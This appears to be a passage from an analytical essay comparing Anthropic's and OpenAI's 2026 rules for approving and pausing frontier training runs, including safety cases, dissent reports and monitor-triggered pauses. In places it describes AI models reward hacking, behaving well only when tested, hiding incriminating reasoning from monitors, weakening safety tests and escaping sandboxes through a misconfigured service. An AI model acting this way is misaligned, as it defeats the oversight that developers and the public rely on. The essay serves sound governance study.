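This detail became important in November, when METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If METR was comparing this with progress without AI, its finding is close to the doubling in Anthropic's policy. But the threshold also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research, so Anthropic could accept METR's finding and still conclude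 that it had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic can do more than the policy requires, but that decision is entirely its own. In April 2026, it clarified in version 3.1 that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

| Version | Starting a run | Continuing a run | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Security in place and next safety level defined | Regular tests; pause if safeguards lag | Safeguards for the model's level |
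| 2.0 (October 2024) | Adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards, with less frequent tests | Adequate safeguards |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | As in 2.0, without the next-level promise | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0, with a narrower security standard |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Delay required in two situations, for highly capable models | Same two situations | Same two situations, plus published risk analysis |

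### Risk Reports and Roadmaps

Version 3.0 of the policy relies much less on fixed conditions and more on published explanations. Anthropic must issue a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers its models pose, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, and the protections in place. It must also explain whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is creating high risk and defends its own work partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain that comparison.

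These reports cover released models and the riskiest models that Anthropic uses internally. They do not have to cover a model that the company is only planning to train. Their schedule is also not tied to training, so the company could start and finish a run between two reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model its staff already use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models.

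Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the review that takes place before internal deployment. The report argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the models are unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment. Reviewers could use the same evidence before a new run, but the report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

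A Risk Report does not automatically stop anything, however bad its findings. One advantage is that staff have less reason to soften findings that won't halt their colleagues' work. But Anthropic could also publish a frank account of serious risks and start its next training run the following day.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, also new in version 3.0, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company says missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on it, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. The policy does not require any training run to wait for a missed goal. Anthropic must report its failures and has said that it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals, one of which was to launch ambitious research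 projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for those projects.

### Who has to approve

The policy gives most of the authority to the chief executive, Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have a smaller role. Anthropic created the Trust to hold the company accountable, and the Trust can appoint some of the directors.

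| Person or body | Must approve | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Risk Reports | Proposes policy changes | |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports; "relevant" development and deployment decisions | Proposes policy changes | Reports of rule-breaking |
| Board | Policy changes; Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals | Choice of outside reviewers | Other Risk Reports; quarterly updates on reported rule-breaking |
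| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside reviewers; Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals | Policy changes | Other Risk Reports; regular briefings, including on training |
| Staff | | Feedback on Risk Reports | Risk Reports, with few or no redactions |

No clause in the policy requires any of them to approve a training run before it starts. The closest requirement is that the Responsible Scaling Officer approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments". Launching a large pretraining run seems to be a relevant development decision, but Anthropic does not define the phrase, and the same officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Anthropic may well have a stricter internal procedure that it has not published.

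A Risk Report could also serve as approval for a run. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report, they make the final decision on "any downstream deployment or development plans". The board and the Trust ordinarily learn of that decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic's risks being small compared with those other developers create anyway. This check is useful because a company in a race will find that argument tempting. But it applies to the report, and the policy does not require a report before each run.

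The directors could presumably still stop a run by overruling the chief executive, if they knew about it in time. The Trust's influence depends partly on the directors it appoints, and it was slow to appoint them. Obsolete cites a TIME report that the Trust would choose three of the five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

In version 3.2, of April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can criticise a report publicly but cannot block a decision. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. A review is compulsory only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report on highly capable models leaves out information that outside researchers would need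 to judge the risk.

Staff who disagree with a decision can comment while colleagues are drafting a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive those comments with the final version. At least 200 employees must see the complete report. All staff with regular clearance saw it until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group to protect its most sensitive information as the company grew.

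Employees can also report a possible breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect employees who report from retaliation, and to tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. In early 2026, it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

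These protections are fairly strong on paper, but they are designed for cases where someone has broken a rule. An employee who thinks a run is too dangerous to start may not be able to point to a rule that it breaks. The yearly outside review has a similar limit, since it checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

### The practices announced in November 2026

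Anthropic appears to set some conditions on training that are not in its published policy. Mathur reports that the company raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. It will postpone the run again if it is not satisfied with its progress in January. Mathur describes the standards only in general terms, and Anthropic itself will judge whether it has met them.

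Anthropic also requires its most sensitive models to use its new restricted clusters, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This partly restores the 2023 policy's idea that security should be in place before the weights exist.

Anthropic's new review of significant algorithmic advances is valuable because it comes before training, and forecasts from earlier models are least reliable when the method changes. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. If reviewers reject the design before the run, researchers can train with the older method.

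Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before training and also when a company begins to use a new frontier model internally. He describes Anthropic's own measures as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework", which the company hopes to formalise over time. Anthropic's written policy does not currently include an assessment at the start of each run, so outsiders cannot hold the company to any particular content or deadline for one.

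The most specific new practice is a trial 14-day wait before a new model that advances the frontier may assist capabilities research. During the wait, staff may still use the model for safety and security research if they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. According to Mynavi News, one aim is to give human researchers time to study the model.

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Without a wait, a company could use a new model to work on its successor the day training finished, before anyone understood how the model behaved. A model with a hidden flaw could pass the flaw on or weaken the tests meant to find it.

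Two weeks is a short wait. If a company trained a new frontier model every six months, it would take up about 8 percent of the interval, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would take up between a third and a half. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

The rule is also open to interpretation. The period begins when training ends, but a company can save usable checkpoints well before then, and it may put one pretrained model through several RL runs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research. The distinction can be hard to draw, because a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and could equally help researchers train a more capable one.

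## What has OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required of training, and who decides?

Since December 2023, OpenAI has promised to stop developing any model that becomes dangerous enough until it works out how to protect that model. It revised this promise in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. The two published versions rely mostly on testing models that are already at least partly trained, and neither requires anyone to approve a large training run before it starts.

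### The 2023 limit on development

The first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) labelled a beta, covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action by the model. Staff would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each. They would test the model first without safeguards and then with them.

The company could release a model only if its second score was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that score was high or below. If the score was still critical, the company could only do work that made the model safer.

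OpenAI defined development broadly, as "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology", so the limit covered pretraining, RL and smaller adjustments. It also wrote that its processes applied to training runs, because staff would test checkpoints along the way. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the critical level, safeguards had to be ready by the time it did. OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not begin a critically dangerous task unless someone explicitly told it to.

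The second score was a poor measure of whether training could safely continue. A model trained to refuse hacking requests will do badly on a hacking test, but it still has the ability, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. OpenAI partly addressed this risk by promising tighter security before any model reached the high level. In 2025 it said that repeating the tests on a safeguarded model was a "flawed approach" and switched to checking each safeguard separately.

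### What changed in April 2025

In the second version, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels. A model now has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

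High capability mainly affects a model's release, but OpenAI must also apply stronger security to a High model during development. If the capability is in cybersecurity, the company must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The more natural reading is that the safeguards must be working, because OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Read on its own, though, the word "specified" would let the company resume once it had written a standard down.

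OpenAI also changed what counts as Critical. The zero-day exploits in the table are attacks that use a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Danger | Critical in 2023 | Critical in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Finds and builds zero-day exploits of every severity in all software, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Same, but for "many hardened real-world critical systems" instead of all software |
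| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process itself | Same, without helping anyone create a known threat |
| AI research | Does AI research fully autonomously, such as finding a way to halve the computation needed | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times faster than in 2024 for several months |
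| Escape and self-copying | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, or steals its own weights | No Critical level |
| Persuasion | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Outside the framework |

The cyber threshold became easier to reach, since a model no longer has to be able to break all software. Most of the other changes narrowed the rule. In 2023, a model that could escape from OpenAI's servers would have counted as Critical for that reason alone. In 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of risks that need more study, where the listed response is to start tracking the ability formally. A model that could escape might still count as Critical for its hacking skills.

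OpenAI also left out the test at every doubling of effective compute and the statement that its processes apply to training runs. The changelog lists neither omission. Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned that the changelog was incomplete. Zvi also rejected what he took to be OpenAI's basic assumption, that layers of ordinary safeguards will be enough for High models and probably even for Critical ones.

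### When the Critical rule takes effect

The 2025 process normally begins with a plan to deploy a model. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. Each test has a score, chosen beforehand, that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can first ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The Safeguards Report describes how someone could still cause severe harm with the model and how well each protection works.

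A model in training enters this process only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that it could pose a severe risk before release. The company then chooses "an appropriate checkpoint" to examine. It does not commit to a number of checkpoints or a maximum interval between them.

Before pretraining starts, there is no checkpoint to examine, so only a forecast could delay the run. OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for any model it forecasts will reach the Critical level, and could in principle delay a run on that basis. But such forecasts are unreliable, and OpenAI does not say how confident it must be in a forecast before the requirement applies. The rule is therefore much more likely to interrupt a run, or prevent a later run on the same model, than to stop the first run from starting.

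GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the unreleased model. It had concluded this the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Any protection OpenAI added in response came after the model's weights existed.

The threshold for AI research could take effect later still. One of its two signs is that OpenAI produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. If "several months" means three, the company would have produced about three new generations before it could confirm the sign. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. The other sign, a research agent that outperforms human scientists, should appear earlier, but testers would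 have to agree on what counts as superhuman research.

### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI can lower its requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would already be more dangerous and its own safeguards could do less about it. The company must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

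This reasoning works better for releases than for training. If anyone can already get weapons advice from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by making its own model refuse. But training a second model under weak security adds to the danger, because thieves could steal that model too, or it could attack other systems itself. Yet the clause covers Critical models, whose safeguards apply during development, so OpenAI could use it to justify training under weaker protections.

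The promise to stay ahead of the rival offers little reassurance when the rival has almost no safeguards. The public announcement is more useful, since outsiders could at least see that OpenAI had lowered its standard and challenge its reasons. But in ordinary reviews, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require any announcement about that judgement, so a comparison with rivals could influence a decision without anyone formally invoking the clause.

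Even with this clause, OpenAI's rule for a company in a close race is stricter on paper than Anthropic's, because it requires a halt unless an exception applies.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its warning about Astra. The company explained that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document mostly dating from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

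The rewrite was not ready in time. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and linked to the April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework. The post also described the safeguards that a Critical model requires. This gave the public some idea of the standard for Astra, but a post about one model is a weaker commitment than a rule for all later models.

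OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version since. Its news page, *Safety*, listed no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI was also still using the old levels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical, up from High for the previous model in that line.

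The practices OpenAI announced alongside the rewrite suggest that the new version will address training more directly. Axios reported that the company was adding stronger monitoring throughout development, introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier, and requiring more protection as it scaled up post-training, the stages after pretraining. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Until it publishes that framework, it can change these practices without formally amending the Preparedness Framework.

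### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second set of rules on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

The newer document applies to much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. These additions could make its reviews broader.

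However, OpenAI extends the review process to internal deployment only for risks from models that get around human oversight, and only in some cases. A model that nobody outside the training team has used would not ordinarily be covered. OpenAI says it may assess risks during development, but it does not commit to doing so at any particular point.

One sentence in the Preparedness Framework comes close to making further training depend on approval. OpenAI writes that if the remaining risk is acceptable, it may approve a model for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)", which implies that someone could withhold approval for further training. But if the risk is unacceptable, OpenAI says only that it will not deploy the model without further safeguards, not that training must stop.

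The Frontier Governance Framework also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the company applies that practice during training, it could act on inconclusive results from a checkpoint instead of waiting for proof.

### Who has the final say

The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision under both versions of the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by refusing to finish its review.

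The 2025 version gave leadership slightly more control over the people who advise it and reduced the information that directors receive automatically.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team | Tests and forecasts risks; reports monthly to the advisory group, leadership and board | Not mentioned |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends; leadership appoints members in consultation with the board | Recommends; leadership appoints members |
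| Chief executive or delegate | Decides by default | Makes all final decisions and can accept remaining risk |
| Board | Receives documents without asking; can reverse decisions | Its safety committee can ask for reports and review decisions; the board can reverse them |

Leadership also appoints the advisory group's chair, who makes any final decision within the group. Members serve one-year terms that leadership can renew, so a member who repeatedly recommends against profitable plans depends on the people behind those plans for reappointment. The arrangement may still work if leadership wants candid advice. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information.

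*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyses which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. The framework's decision rules largely support the conclusion in the paper's title. OpenAI commits to halting development at the Critical level, but the chief executive decides whether the company has met its conditions for continuing, and can accept the remaining risk. Only the board has written authority to overrule that decision.

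The same rules cover releases in much more detail than training. The advisory group's regular duties concern "each deployment", and leadership's listed duties include deployment go/no-go decisions. OpenAI does not mention an equivalent decision to begin a training run. Leadership makes "all final decisions", which presumably include whether to start a run, but the advisory group has no stated duty to examine the plan first. The group can still raise concerns early by recommending changes or investments that upcoming models will need.

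OpenAI's account from November 2026 leaves the Safety Advisory Group's role in training similarly open. OpenAI wrote that staff judgments about whether a model's protections are sufficient at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under this wording, staff could complete some reviews without either body.

### Whether the board's committee can stop training

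OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing "major model releases". The framework published two months later allows the committee to review leadership's decisions and demand reports and information, without limiting this to releases.

The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Because leadership makes all final decisions under the framework, this power apparently covers decisions to continue training as well as decisions to release a model. The framework does not give the committee the same power to act alone, but the committee could object to a run and ask the full board to stop it.

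When directors learn of a training decision may matter more than their formal authority over it. Under the 2023 rules, directors received monthly reports and would have seen forecasts of coming risks. Under the 2025 framework, the committee is promised "visibility into processes" and must request anything further. Directors who mainly see material about planned releases could learn of a risky training decision only after the run has finished.

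OpenAI restructured in 2025, and the committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. The April 2025 framework predates this change and refers to the "OpenAI Board of Directors". The Frontier Governance Framework, written after the restructuring, refers readers to the April 2025 framework for details of the decision rules. It adds that OpenAI will present material changes in the newer framework to the committee "for oversight", which does not necessarily mean the committee must approve them. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks for the purposes of European law.

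### The July 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI said the team remained. Both accounts could be partly true if the company kept a team of that name but moved some of its people or duties elsewhere.

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated team to test models, forecast risks and report on them, so disbanding that team would have broken a clear commitment. The 2025 version assigns no duties to the team by name, so OpenAI could reorganise it without amending the framework. Someone still has to prepare the reports the Safety Advisory Group relies on, but outsiders can be less sure who does.

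The safety teams now come under a vice president of research and safety, whom Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* names as Amelia Glaese. OpenAI combined the fields so that safety staff can influence a model earlier in its development. This is a sensible aim for training decisions, because a separate team that first sees a nearly finished model can recommend safeguards but cannot change the data or the method without asking researchers to repeat expensive work.

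The objection to this arrangement is that it makes the people who judge the risk less independent. An executive responsible for both research and safety has to want the next model to succeed and also be ready to stop it. If that executive settles a disagreement between researchers and safety staff, the Safety Advisory Group may never hear about it. A separate safety chief could more easily take the dispute to the chief executive or the board.

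Glaese's remarks in August are some evidence that an executive in this position can refuse researchers. She said that for as long as teams took to meet the stricter requirements for training, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". But she was describing a response to a serious public incident, when the company's top leaders supported stopping work. A better test of the new structure would be a run that worried safety staff when no outsider knew there was a problem.

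## What does OpenAI now ask for before a reinforcement learning run continues?

When Glaese spoke in August about the stricter requirements for training, OpenAI had published little about who would judge whether a team had met them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, explains much of this and appears to be the most detailed public description of a training gate by any developer. The training team writes down why it is safe to continue the run, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument, and senior leaders review the argument and the colleague's criticisms. Any one of those leaders can stop the run.

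The procedure covers only RL, so a company could pretrain a larger model without it. It is also unclear whether the procedure applies before a run starts. OpenAI wrote of documentation "before continuing" a run, but *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a requirement that also applies before starting one. If the rule covers only continuing, a team can start without approval and use the early checkpoints as evidence, but the model would have been acting with tools before anyone approved the run.

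### How a safety case works

OpenAI wants the documentation to become a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The paper includes training and fine-tuning among the activities that a developer should be able to justify with a safety case.

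A test report lists results, but the writer of a safety case must also explain why those results support the conclusion. The writer starts with one main claim, divides it into supporting claims, gives evidence for each, and states what remains in doubt.

This example is invented and does not come from an OpenAI document. Suppose a team wants to continue an RL run for two more weeks. The model writes and runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. The team's top claim is that continuing for two weeks, on this cluster and with these tools, poses no unacceptable risk.

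| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward the model for misbehaving | Staff repaired 40 tasks that the model could pass by cheating; the latest checkpoint cheats no more often than the starting model | The model may recognise tests and behave better in them |
| The model cannot reach outside systems | The company's strongest model attacked the sandbox for a week and did not get out | The model in training may learn better attacks |
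| Staff would notice an escape attempt and stop the run in time | The monitor caught 97 of 100 attempts that staff had planted; a practice shutdown took six minutes | Real attempts may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| The model will not outgrow its safeguards within two weeks | In smaller trial runs, hacking ability rose slowly | Small runs may be a poor guide to large ones |

When the argument is laid out like this, a reviewer can challenge a particular step, for example by asking who planted the 100 attempts and whether they resembled anything a model had actually done.

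The team also has to show that its protections will not fail together. Suppose the sandbox stops 99 of every 100 escape attempts and the monitor notices 97 of every 100. If the failures are unrelated, about 3 attempts in 10,000 will get out unnoticed. But if every attack that breaks the sandbox also lets the model switch off the monitor, 100 in 10,000 will. Testing each protection on its own would give the same results in both cases, so the team needs separate evidence that one attack cannot defeat both.

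In November, Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, publicly described its work. According to Zvi, Apollo will assess four supporting claims: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions; that strong tests fail to bring subversion out; that models have refrained from it during internal use; and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are useful because evidence could disprove each of them, but they concern covert behaviour, so they would not be enough for a model that openly goes beyond its task.

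People can also disagree about what risk is acceptable, even when the evidence is good. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Zvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes its RL must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He argues that the public expects a guarantee that training will not interfere with other people's systems, and that if OpenAI cannot easily give one, that is the company's problem. Zvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could pay for all the damage, but not if the damage might be catastrophic. In the example above, Heelan would presumably reject "no unacceptable risk" as the top claim and require the team to show that no outsider would be affected.

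### What the training team has to document

The technical part of the documentation covers how the team trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it.

OpenAI's main concern in training is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. If the grading software rewards this, the model learns to cheat. According to 卜, OpenAI uses AI agents to find and repair flawed training tasks, alongside automated and human reviews of the data. Teams also adjust the graders to penalise cheating. Zvi's outline of the document also lists an analysis of earlier runs and worst-case stress tests.

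The team has to check whether the model can tell when it is being tested, because a model that can tell may behave well only during tests. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to set specific thresholds at which this problem blocks a run. Such thresholds would be useful because leaders would find a number fixed in advance harder to dismiss than a general worry about test results.

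OpenAI also tells developers not to let automated graders see a model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. If graders penalised incriminating reasoning, the model could learn to stop writing it down while still misbehaving, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was already harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. A team training a successor to Astra therefore could not simply reuse an earlier argument that its monitors would catch misbehaviour.

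For containment, OpenAI recommends several layers of security around the sandbox and the computers that host it. It also recommends that teams attack these systems repeatedly to find weaknesses, including with checkpoints from frontier runs. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI wants a safety analysis before anyone uses checkpoints this way. That is sensible because the test involves encouraging a capable model to break out. In November, OpenAI added that it considers training frontier models with no live internet access responsible.

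The monitoring system should have high recall, meaning it misses very little, even if it raises more false alarms. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models being watched, though the figure varied widely between workloads.

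### Dissent and approval

After the training team makes its case, someone else writes a dissent report, giving any holes they find in the argument and an independent assessment of the risk. The team has to respond. Zvi's outline pairs these dissents with pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. In the invented example, a dissenter might imagine that the model escaped through a server that nobody had thought to attack, and ask the team to show that it had tested every server within reach.

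The dissent report is a good feature of the design because the people who write a safety case usually want the run to continue, and they know far more about it than the executives who read their work. The report gives the executives a list of objections and shows them whether the team has good answers.

How well it works will depend on who writes it. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether the author comes from another team or the same one. A teammate would understand the run better but would have to criticise close colleagues, and might also want the run to succeed.

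Dissenters may also worry about their jobs. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public on 1 October, three days after the date on the guidelines. The company accused them of passing on sensitive information, some of it to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. Mediafax reports that the researchers wrote to the board that they had acted within their duties and called the dismissals terrible for the colleagues who remained. An OpenAI research manager wrote in an internal note that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, and that he fully agreed with the researchers' recommendations on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection. The case was about sharing information rather than writing an official dissent, but that difference may not reassure employees who are considering one.

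The safety case then goes to three senior leaders: the head of research or a research vice president, the Head of Safety, and the Chief Scientist. Each can veto the run, so all three must be persuaded. On paper, the veto gives the Head of Safety more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations.

All three are company executives, however, and the safety executive may not be independent of the research side. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a July 2026 newsletter article by aidatumpoint, points out that safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In September, the Wall Street Journal described Saachi Jain as OpenAI's head of safety systems. If she is the Head of Safety in this procedure, she presumably has to be ready to veto a run that her superiors want. Glaese, whose title covers both safety and research, could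 conceivably be the research approver for the same run.

The approvers may also have less time for each decision. Chen wrote in his memo about the reorganisation, which the newsletter quotes, that "we are training models at a much faster cadence". Giving three people a veto adds less protection if they are all busy, rely on the same summary and face the same deadline.

Zvi wants many more veto points, ideally including the board and members of the technical staff. Technical staff may know about problems that never reach an executive, and directors do not depend on the chief executive for promotion. But a run could stall over a minor disagreement, particularly if hundreds of employees could each veto it. A company could avoid this by letting a few staff members, acting together, refer a decision to the board.

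It is also unclear whether a veto binds the chief executive. At least until OpenAI publishes its new framework, the chief executive could presumably overrule the Head of Safety under the April 2025 one.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the senior OpenAI leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. That gives them a personal reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to describe any that happen as minor. Records that can't be altered make that harder to do. OpenAI would also share safety cases with internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check what the team has written.

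Approvers also need to know the residual risk, the danger that remains after all the safeguards. The document has a heading on "residual risk completeness", which suggests that a team should account for all the remaining danger, including the parts it has not measured. In the invented example, a frank team would report that the monitor missed 3 of 100 planted attempts and that nobody knows how many real ones it would miss. An executive could still approve the run, but could not later claim that the team had called it risk-free.

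### What can stop a run after approval

A safety case can stop being true during a run. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI wants staff to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. This would apply even if the models had done nothing wrong, because a run that relies on a broken sandbox no longer has the protection its leaders approved.

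If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should also pause automatically, so that a misbehaving model doesn't keep running while an engineer is away or asleep.

OpenAI already had a related rule. In August, the company wrote that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm was false. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the monitors first detected a problem.

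The two rules are considerably stronger together than either would be alone, because they deal with different failures. An engineer can prevent the automatic pause by acknowledging an alert immediately, without solving the problem. The August rule would still call for a pause if the engineer remained unsure, but it depends on staff to carry it out.

OpenAI also wants developers to be able to roll a model back to a checkpoint from before the problem. This may not be enough, because the faulty model could already have influenced other models, for example by writing practice problems for one or grading another's answers. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants teams to be able to trace all such uses so that they can remove the effects if necessary.

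### Investigating misbehaviour

After a serious incident, researchers should look for its cause in the training process. They can run an ablation experiment, in which they remove one ingredient of training, such as a suspect group of tasks, and see whether the misbehaviour disappears. They can also run a resampling experiment, in which the model chooses again from the same situation many times. If a model that tried to escape does so again in 40 of 100 repeats, the original attempt was not a fluke.

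The results could improve the next safety case. If removing the suspect tasks fixes the problem, the team has evidence that its revised training is safer. If nobody can find the cause, approvers have good reason to doubt the claim that training does not reward misbehaviour.

OpenAI wants investigators to give colleagues regular updates. Staff could also apply to see the original records and samples of the misaligned model's output. The company would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after the investigation. The public therefore might not hear of an incident until long after leaders had decided whether to resume training.

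The guidelines also set out how the response should escalate as incidents become more severe. Zvi most wanted a rule that an attempt counts as a misalignment incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up, but he could not find one there. His objection is strong, because a blocked escape attempt still reveals a problem with the model, and the sandbox might fail in a later run. OpenAI's monitors look for attempts to defeat safeguards, so a blocked attempt could still trigger an alert and a pause. But if it isn't formally classed as an incident, staff might resume the run without looking for the cause.

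### What a safety case can establish

Zvi worries about safety cases based on a list of hazards, because a team gathers no evidence and builds no safeguards for a hazard it hasn't thought of. In OpenAI's September incident, for example, a team might well have listed "the model reaches the internet" as a hazard and still overlooked the misconfigured network service that the model exploited.

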